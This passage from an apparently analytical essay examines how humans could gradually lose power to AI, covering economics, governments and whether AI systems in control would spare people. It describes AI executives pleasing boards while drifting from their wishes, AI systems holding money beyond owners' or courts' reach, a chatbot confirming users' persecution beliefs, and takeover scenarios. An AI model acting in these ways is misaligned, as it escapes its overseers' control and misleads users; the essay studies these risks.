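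Critch replied that boards would give up control in small steps. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that kept them while others didn't would fall behind, and the boards fail to agree. Antitrust law may make such an agreement harder.

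Critch also thinks small imperfections could accumulate. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would be left. But after the first thousand decisions about 90 percent would remain, and owners who noticed the loss then could intervene, so the calculation is alarming only if they don't notice or can't act.

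Christiano did not accept that an AI that behaves this way is serving its board. Keeping people satisfied with each decision while moving ever further from what they want is a standard example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. He thought that if companies solved this problem, competition would cost shareholders very little. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a few large states have the power to regulate companies and a strong motive to avoid their own extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that humans will gradually give up control in a race between cultures and go extinct this century, and no more than about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

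Christiano's objection is convincing for companies whose AI systems do what the owners want even when nobody is checking. Critch's reply then depends on owners knowingly accepting worse service, and they would have good reasons to stop before it killed them. But the objection is only a reason to think shareholders would be safe, not people in general. It is also much weaker when AI systems keep the proceeds themselves, as in Critch's fourth version, because they could use everything they earn for their own purposes without failing any owner.

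### When AI systems own part of the wealth

Suppose people own 90 units of wealth, which grow by 5 percent a year, and AI systems own 10 units, which grow by 25 percent a year. The two holdings are equal after *t* years, when 90 × 1.05^t = 10 × 1.25^t. This gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.25/1.05), or about 12.6 years.

| Year | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
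| 13 | 170 | 182 | 48% |
| 26 | 320 | 3,309 | 9% |
| 39 | 603 | 60,185 | 1% |

After 39 years, people are more than six times richer than at the start but own only 1 percent of all wealth. Nobody has taken anything from them, and their wealth has grown every year. How fast their share shrinks depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If AI wealth grew by 7 percent a year instead of 25, it would take 116 years to equal human wealth.

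AI wealth might grow faster because AI systems earn higher returns, or because they reinvest more of what they earn. For example, both sides could earn 25 percent a year, with AI systems reinvesting all of it and people spending four fifths of their income. People would then spend 18 units in the first year, and more each year as they got richer. If they kept their spending at 18 units instead, their share of total wealth would never fall below 64 percent. People with enough capital could therefore keep much of their influence by holding their standard of living at its starting level.

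Christiano similarly estimated that if most investors save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent, that person's share falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller, about 31 percent. Such high rates are realistic only for people whose income is many times what they need, not for those who spend all their wages on rent and food.

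AI systems also need some way to own wealth, which current law doesn't allow. A legislature could give them property rights. Without such a law, an AI system might control money through a company whose human directors approve whatever it proposes, or through a digital currency account that only it holds the key to. Either way, it must be able to receive payments and spend them without permission, find others willing to deal with it, and prevent its owner or a court from taking the money back. If it can't do all of this, the wealth that grows by 25 percent belongs to the people who own the AI, and the table then describes a small group of rich owners leaving everybody else behind.

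### Comparative advantage without a living wage

The economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His 2024 Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, since republished with clarifications, relies on comparative advantage, which means being able to do something while giving up less in other work than a competitor would. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient for an hour, while a human doctor can produce $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it on the patient would waste $1,000, so the human doctor treats the patient instead.

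People keep an advantage in routine work because computing power is limited and they don't need any to think. Smith argues that this advantage would last even as computers become cheaper, because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for AI. Diverting AI to routine work would therefore mean giving up more and more value, and people's pay might rise too.

Restrepo agrees that people could keep working, but not that their pay would keep up with the economy. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is essential for growth. If AI left any essential task entirely to a fixed number of people, that task would eventually hold up everything else, so AI has to do some of each one. This is compatible with comparative advantage, since a very large country may produce two goods while its small trading partner specialises in one of them. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing power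 then settles at a constant level and wages stop rising. Less essential work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, may remain entirely human, but it cannot pay more than the cost of automating it.

Even a wage that benefits both sides can be too low to live on. If two dollars' worth of computing power can replace a day of somebody's work, no employer will pay that person more than two dollars a day. A worker who needs ten dollars' worth of food a day can't live on that.

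Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how wages could fall that far with a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital. The exponents *a* and *b* describe how strongly output responds to each. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to *A* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ. AI that can replace any worker in effect increases *L*.

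In an invented example, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to land, which nobody can produce. If labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by only 37 percent, and a 58 percent improvement in technology would cancel the fall. Barnett thinks such improvements could keep wages high for many years after AI can do all work, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years.

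In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers died and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers that need less energy than people would remove this floor. Barnett's personal guess is that there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. This guess covers only wages, and people might still live well on dividends, charity or state benefits.

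Smith also recognises that comparative advantage may not protect people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and human care they needed became more profitable to use in other ways. If AI owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. Smith's optimism therefore depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, and he favours laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. His position is much weaker than the claim that comparative advantage will always protect workers.

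### A taste for human work

People might still pay for some things because a person makes or performs them. Philip Trammell sets out the best case for this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using a consumer who gets much more from machine-made goods than from human work but eventually has enough of them. The consumer's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Suppose *L* stays at 1. When *K* is also 1, human work receives 9 percent of spending. When *K* rises to 5, it receives 52 percent, and when *K* is 10, nearly 99 percent. Additional machine-made goods have become almost worthless, while a concert by human musicians is as enjoyable as before.

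Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Beaches and land may stay scarce too, and people have limited time, so they may choose machine entertainment over a human concert even if the concert is free. Some spending also has no natural limit because only the amount relative to rivals matters. Two opponents in a lawsuit or an arms race can both double their spending, and each will still want to outspend the other.

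In a balance among many AI systems, the arms race could absorb a great deal of money. The consumer in Trammell's example is also a person, whereas an AI system may have no reason to prefer a human violinist. If AI systems do most of the spending, people's preference for human work can support wages only out of the money people still have. Musicians and their audiences could pay one another indefinitely, but their incomes would make up a small part of the economy.

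### Living on capital

If wages shrink, people can live on what they own, but Trammell and Patel show that this would protect them unequally. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

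Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

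People with a little capital may have to sell it. Someone with no wages and $100,000 in shares that return 10 percent a year can spend $10,000 a year indefinitely. If they need $15,000, they must sell shares every year, and the money runs out in the twelfth year. With $150,000, they could have lived on the returns indefinitely. Every sale is voluntary, and the buyers may be AI systems or the people who own them.

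People who keep their shares need both title, the legal right to the proceeds, and control, the ability to make managers pay out the proceeds or use the assets differently. Whether their title is safe depends on the law that AI systems uphold. The board members in Critch's story still have title, but they no longer understand what their companies do. A company might reinvest every profit and never pay a dividend, leaving its owners rich on paper but unable to buy anything. It might also dilute their holdings by issuing new shares. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it, but would own only a hundredth if the directors issued another 900 shares to AI suppliers.

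Smith grants that his argument assumes people own the AI, and he worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income, or paying a universal income from the gains. Either would help people who own nothing, if governments were still able and willing to collect the money.

### Evidence from the labour market in 2026

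The best-known recent data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

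The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* reports that employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was stable or rising where they use it more to assist workers. Base pay had changed little. This pattern fits the idea that AI is replacing some beginners, and it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

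The employment gap does not establish that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the general method, which compares occupations' exposure to AI with changes in their employment. Anything else that affects the same occupations at the same time can produce a similar result.

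The evidence from France is also inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers and says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. It adds that some companies blame AI for redundancies that have other causes.

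Two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms that Genre and Parpais describe for the Banque de France. The firms expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

These studies mainly address whether firms are replacing workers. They do not measure whether AI systems control wealth or whether producers are turning away from human customers. Employment figures would also give little warning of the later steps. In Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job, at higher average pay than before AI, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

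## How governments stop depending on their citizens

Governments have served citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey the law without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep states working for people. If AI supplies what citizens used to supply, governments could stop listening to them while still holding elections. People who no longer earn wages could still live well if their government taxed AI income and shared it out, but having the votes to demand this might not be enough.

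### What governments get from people

A government that taxes workers collects more when they earn more. Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 per person and raises each person's earnings by $4,000 a year for 20 years. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $24,000. If AI can do most of what the course teaches, earnings may rise by only $500 a year, and the government gets back $3,000. Voters may still want the course, but it no longer pays for itself, and a power station for an AI company might bring in more revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocratic governments have had economic reasons to educate their people. They add that in South Korea and Taiwan this education helped bring about democracy after two generations.

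Armies and police forces restrain governments because they are made up of people. A government can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, and soldiers may refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons have no families to protect, so they would not restrain a government in this way. The government would still depend on the technicians who maintain them, but it is much easier to keep a few hundred technicians loyal than several hundred thousand soldiers.

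Officials can also refuse or delay orders, leak information, and use some discretion in applying the rules. But some of them take bribes or build up their own power, so governments have good reasons to replace them with AI that works around the clock and treats similar cases alike. Citizens might welcome the change, since Kulveit and colleagues expect it to reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services. However, citizens can question an official, while an AI decision may be so complex that they need another AI to review it. Laws drafted by AI could also become too complicated for anyone to follow without help. Most people already need a lawyer for difficult cases, and an AI adviser that worked for them would be cheaper, but they would be worse off if the only advisers available belonged to the government or company on the other side.

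Even dictatorships need some consent. Most people pay their taxes and obey most laws without a police officer watching, and a government that loses this cooperation has to spend far more on enforcement and may even face a revolt. AI reduces both dangers because it can monitor people cheaply and identify protest organisers early. A government that no longer depends on taxes from wages also has less to lose from a general strike.

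### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government lives mainly on a natural resource rather than on taxes from its people. Countries rich in resources have tended to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Once AI brings in the money, much of the incentive to invest in people disappears, which they call the intelligence curse. Even if parents prefer human teachers, a government that has no use for educated workers has little financial reason to pay for schools.

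Most governments still depend heavily on their citizens for revenue. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Some rentier states provide well for their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that Oman and most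 other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because their rulers faced credible threats of revolt. Norway's people have benefited even more from oil, and the country now has a fund worth over $300,000 per person, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have worse effects than oil. Oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and workers, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries, since the oil will run out. AI could replace all of these people, and it doesn't run out. Drago and Laine also doubt that threats of revolt would win people another welfare state like Oman's. Surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts easier to stop, and a ruler who gives way can return to repression once the threat has passed. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy to escape the curse.

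### Oil income and democracy

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Oil states might be authoritarian for other reasons, such as weak institutions that predate the oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their calculations suggested the opposite.

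Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the oil industry or renegotiated its contracts. One estimate puts their share of the profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. The table gives the yearly chance of a transition to democracy before and after this change. Countries count as oil producers if they had more than $100 of oil income per person.

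| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, 56 percent of autocracies without oil would become democratic within 22 years, but only 29 percent of those with oil. For countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly chance of becoming democratic was 0.74 percent. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much faster. A researcher who looked only at oil states could easily conclude that oil had done no harm.

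Although this difference is large, Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states since the mid-1980s. They also say they cannot prove that government control of the profits made the difference, because the records of nationalisation are too unreliable. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, nevertheless finds robust evidence in the wider literature that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross add that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. If income from AI worked like income from oil, it would help autocrats stay in power, but we would have much less reason to expect it to bring down democracies.

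### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

Governments may once have given men the vote in return for military service. They may also have feared that armed and trained conscripts would revolt. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested both explanations in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. If the vote was a reward, governments should have extended it to more men during wars, when soldiers were risking their lives. If rulers feared revolt, democratic reforms of all kinds should have followed soon after wars, when the soldiers came home.

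The data begin in 1817 and include each country only for the years in which some men still lacked the vote. Each of the 1,371 observations covers one country in one year, and in 47 of them the government extended the vote to more men. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime, and it had no connection with other democratic reforms. These results fit the idea that governments extended the vote as a reward better than the idea that they did so out of fear. However, 47 extensions are few, and an earlier study by Stephan Pfaffenzeller, which mostly compared different countries rather than following them over time, found no effect of conscription on democracy.

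Britain ended national service in the early 1960s and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and people in both countries kept the vote. The need for soldiers may therefore help people win rights without being necessary to keep them. But both governments still needed their citizens' taxes and work.

Fear of revolt has better support in Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, who model an elite that can prevent a revolution either by extending the vote or by repression. Let *A* be what each member of the elite receives per year while it rules alone, and *D* what they receive once they share power. Let β be the value they place on next year's income relative to this year's. They prefer to extend the vote if repression would cost each of them more than

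(*A* − *D*) / (1 − β).

If *A* is 10, *D* is 7 and β is 0.9, each member of the elite loses 3 / 0.1 = 30 units by sharing power. The elite gives people the vote if repressing them would mean losing 40 units, but represses them if surveillance and drones reduce that loss to 20.

Aidt and Jensen measured how threatened rulers felt by counting revolutionary events in other European countries between 1820 and 1938. With each additional event, the share of men who could vote rose by two percentage points, and the odds of a major reform rose by 75 percent, which would turn a 3 percent chance into about 5 percent. Something else may have spread across borders along with the news of revolutions, but to explain the whole result, it would need at least 2.5 times as much influence as everything Aidt and Jensen controlled for. People thus seem to have gained power partly because it was hard to keep them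 out by force, and AI may make that easier.

### Where AI differs from oil

Oil money strengthened autocrats only once governments controlled it, whereas private companies own most of today's leading AI. These companies could move their profits and data centres to whichever country taxes them least. A government that fails to tax them remains dependent on its citizens and may become poorer. If AI systems came to own themselves and balanced one another, they might no longer need governments as well as citizens. Officials would then have a reason to side with ordinary people, but might have little power left to help them.

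Norway's success is good evidence that strong institutions can manage an oil windfall, but those institutions have never had to survive under a government that didn't need its citizens. About 70 percent of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army, courts and ministries.

Unlike oil, AI can also help citizens deal with their government. It can explain a budget to voters, and it could give them cheap legal advice, help them organise and make it easier to catch officials lying. Citizens might then demand more from their government, even though it needed them less. This depends on people having AI systems that work for them, and on the government not having much better ones that work against them.

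### When rivals don't wait for people

Even a government that wants to keep people in charge may find that doing so puts its country at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. Drago and Laine fear that any country that taxes AI companies to fund a basic income would also fall behind.

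Suppose two blocs, each run largely by AI, start out equally strong. One pays its people an income and lets them review major decisions, which reduces its growth from 20 to 18 percent a year. After ten years it has 85 percent of its rival's strength, and after 41 years it has half. Delays in a crisis could matter even more than slower growth. If AI systems can disable a power grid in minutes, a bloc that waits for a human committee to approve its response may no longer be able to respond.

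In a stable balance, no power ever wins, so this pressure would never end. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies under similar pressure that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put more into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. The model is about a race to be first, so it applies to rival states only to the extent that being first matters as much to them.

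However, a balance can leave some room for slower decisions. In the earlier example of three states with 40, 30 and 30 units of strength, one of the weaker states could fall to 25 and still be safe, because it and the other weaker state would together have 55 against the strongest state's 40. It could therefore keep people involved as long as it trusted its ally. Human review may even be an advantage if it catches serious mistakes. A bloc that gives its weapons to AI it can't control may have more to fear from that AI than from its rival.

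Rivals could also agree to keep people involved in certain decisions. In 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are hard to verify because a government can remove people from the process by changing its software. They are also easier to keep for a rare decision than for thousands of daily ones about budgets, policing and trade.

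### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose influence in the economy could use their government or culture to win it back, but that economic power can also shape government and culture. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly use growing profits to lobby for lighter regulation and make replacing people seem normal, which would increase their profits further.

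Some remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays everyone a basic income from taxes on AI, people become less dependent on employers but more dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Rules against manipulative AI media would give governments more say over what citizens read. Giving voters more power over the government could help, but it would also increase the influence of anyone who can shape their opinions.

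AI could remove a limit on how harmful a culture can become. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other even if the ideas were disastrous for people. Voters who get their news, advice and companionship from AI might also come to accept political changes they would once have resisted.

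How much influence people lose depends on how strongly losses in the economy and in politics cause each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in either area causes a loss of half a point in the other. Each further loss is then smaller than the last, and people end up losing about 13 points of economic influence and 7 of political influence. If each lost point instead causes a loss of more than one point in the other area, the losses keep growing until people have almost no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that these connections exist but do not estimate their strength, so it is uncertain whether the process would stop by itself.

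### Evidence from chatbot conversations

The cultural part of this argument depends on people letting AI influence what they believe and do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often a conversation might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

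The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

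Evidence of harm was rarer. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following advice don't always return to the conversation and say so.

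Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to be rated positively. They also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the increase, partly because the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

The study examined separate conversations with one company's chatbot, so it couldn't show whether anyone grew more dependent on AI over time. It also didn't measure political influence. People who have accurate beliefs and act on their own values can still have no say in how their country is run. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. The positive ratings are more worrying, because people who are happy to hand over a decision have little reason to take it back.

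### Resistance

Jedlička thinks people would resist much more than such scenarios assume, and sees early signs of this in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction strong enough to redirect AI before the feared abilities exist.

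Jedlička's main historical examples are the English textile workers known as Luddites, who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The government defeated both movements. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and after the riots of 1830, courts had 19 people hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. But many farmers were slow to bring back their threshing machines, so the labourers did delay the technology.

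Aidt and Jensen's findings support Jedlička more strongly, because they link the threat of revolt to lasting political rights across much of Europe. But the people who threaten revolt don't always get those rights. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, passed soon after farm labourers began the Swing Riots, gave the vote to many middle-class men but to almost none of the labourers.

Resistance to AI may come too late to be effective. Hollywood writers had leverage when they went on strike because the studios needed scripts, but people whom AI has already replaced cannot put pressure on their former employers by striking. In the nineteenth century, rulers also gave way to revolutionary threats when repression was expensive. Jedlička accepts that a government might strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing an uprising.

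Resistance could succeed if it comes early, while the state still needs its citizens' taxes. Voters could demand limits on automated government, or a right to human officials and judges. Jedlička expects the European Union's job protection and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to lead to different outcomes than in the United States. These differences would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. But a country that successfully limits AI still has to deal with rivals that don't, and its citizens may abandon the limits if they come to see them as a threat to national security.

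Resistance could also turn exclusion into open conflict. Jedlička imagines a society split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. Much of the fighting might therefore be between people. A rival AI power could arm one side to weaken the country, as the superpowers armed rebels during the Cold War.

Rulers who foresee this have a reason to keep people comfortable, as the Sultan of Oman did. That reason lasts only as long as a revolt would be worse for them than paying to keep people comfortable.

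## Whether AI systems that care a little about people would pay to keep them safe

An AI system with nothing to fear from people might still look after them out of residual concern, which is a small preference that people fare well in a system with other main goals. AI systems may one day control so many resources that a tiny fraction could give everybody a good life. But for that to happen, the concern has to be for something people actually want. And if many AI systems share the concern, each would rather that another provided the resources.

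### The dispute about small kindness

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued in a series of online comments about whether an AI system that had taken over the world would let people die for a trivial gain. Christiano thinks it could well care enough to keep them alive. People kill cows for meat, but few would kill one for no benefit, and Christiano believes humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on giving weaker creatures what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so it would be odd to feel sure that AI systems will care a million times less than humans do. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

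Soares accepts that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI system devoted a trillionth of its resources to giving them what they want, in precisely the right way. A trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly twenty times the power humanity uses today. If AI systems eventually used a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth would be 100 million stars.

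Soares doubts that an AI system's concern for people would be of the right kind. Soares might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship, a change they never asked for. An AI system with a slight interest in people might likewise use a trillionth of its resources to turn them into something it likes better. Christiano replies that anyone trying to help creatures who can talk would ask them, and would try something else if they objected. This takes only ordinary respect for other people's choices, not a deep theory of what is good for them. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting that such an AI system would keep people alive and alter them.

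Christiano's case that some concern is likely is stronger than Soares's case against it, since Soares offers no strong reason why concern should be far rarer in AI systems than in people. But a small concern protects the weak only when no stronger interest competes with it. People pay for nature reserves and also keep billions of chickens in cages, because cheap eggs matter more to them than what chickens want. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, mostly for reasons other than a complete lack of concern, such as fighting during the takeover.

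In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that AI systems in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing people. Greenblatt sees a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that such a motive would exist and suffice. One commenter who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These estimates are guesses, and the wide gap between them shows how uncertain the question is.

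### From a small preference to actual spending

According to a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, an AI system could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky warns against taking comfort from such small numbers. A system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045 percent of its energy income by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people will be safe merely because sparing them takes few resources, but a weaker answer to Christiano, who assumes that the AI system cares a little about people.

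How much people benefit from an AI system's slight concern for them depends on how the system weighs that concern. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines a system that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to keep them alive. But if it gains only 10 points from each star that people own, it would give them no more stars than they need to survive, so they would be safe but own almost nothing.

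Another commenter imagines a system that judges only how matter ends up arranged. It slightly prefers a universe with people to the same universe without them, but it would rather have another solar system full of computers than one with people in it, so people get nothing despite its preference for them. Greenblatt answers that humans don't generally reason like this. If they met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, few would kill them to use the planet more efficiently. So Christiano's trillionth requires more than a slight liking for people. The system has to be willing to spend resources on their safety even when it could use those resources to get more of something else it values.

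### Who pays when everyone benefits

If a single AI system is in control, people are safe as long as it values their safety more than the resources needed to protect them. Human welfare becomes a public good when there are many systems that value it, because each benefits from people being safe whether or not it contributed.

Suppose protecting people takes 100 units of resources, and each of 100 AI systems would give up to 3 units to have them protected. Together, the systems value this protection at 300 units, three times what it requires. If each contributed 1 unit, each would be 2 units better off. But a system that protected people alone would give up 100 units for something it values at 3.

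Whether the systems would contribute together depends on what a partial contribution achieves. If each unit provides a hundredth of the protection, a system that contributes one unit gets back only 0.03 units of value, whatever the others do. Each system therefore does better to keep its unit, and nobody protects people, which is the free-rider problem. If protection is all-or-nothing and requires all 100 units, a system that expects the other 99 to contribute will do so too, because its one unit secures protection it values at 3. Everyone contributing is then an equilibrium, but so is no one contributing, because a single unit achieves nothing on its own.

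The all-or-nothing case is fragile. If each system has a 1 percent chance of failing to pay, there is only a 37 percent chance that the other 99 all pay. Without a refund, a payment of 1 then brings an expected benefit of 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, which is barely worth it. If the chance of failure is 2 percent, the expected benefit falls to 0.41, which is less than the payment, so a sensible system would not pay.

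One devoted system can solve the problem. If it values people's safety at 150, it can pay the full 100 and still be 50 better off, while the other 99 systems benefit for free. Several devoted systems may do worse than one. Suppose 20 systems each value protection at 150 and must decide simultaneously without communicating. Each hopes another will pay. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each pays just often enough that the others are indifferent between paying and not paying, and there is a 65 percent chance that nobody pays. Systems that can talk would agree on who pays, or draw lots.

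Concern that would be enough to protect people if one AI system held all the power can therefore fail to protect them when power is divided. Suppose keeping people safe takes a billionth of all resources, and a single system that owns everything would spend up to two billionths on it. That system would keep people safe. Now divide its resources equally among 20 systems, each willing to spend two billionths of what it owns. Together they would still spend up to twice what is needed, but each alone would spend at most a tenth of it. This problem doesn't arise if the amount a system would spend doesn't depend on its wealth. A system willing to spend two billionths of all resources, however much it owned, would cover the full amount even if it owned only a twentieth of everything.

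*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning language models, which work through a problem before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. This is weak evidence of how AI systems would treat a third party they cared about, because the payoffs in these games go to the players themselves. But it suggests that greater intelligence alone will not make AI systems contribute.

### The Forethought model

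Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines goods that many people value for moral reasons without benefiting from them personally, such as poverty relief in distant countries. In its model, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each, and everything costs $1 per unit. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on projects that only they value, and *g* is what everyone together spends on a good that all of them value. Forethought's example of a private project is a simulation of oneself. The shared good could be new civilisations full of flourishing people.

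| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
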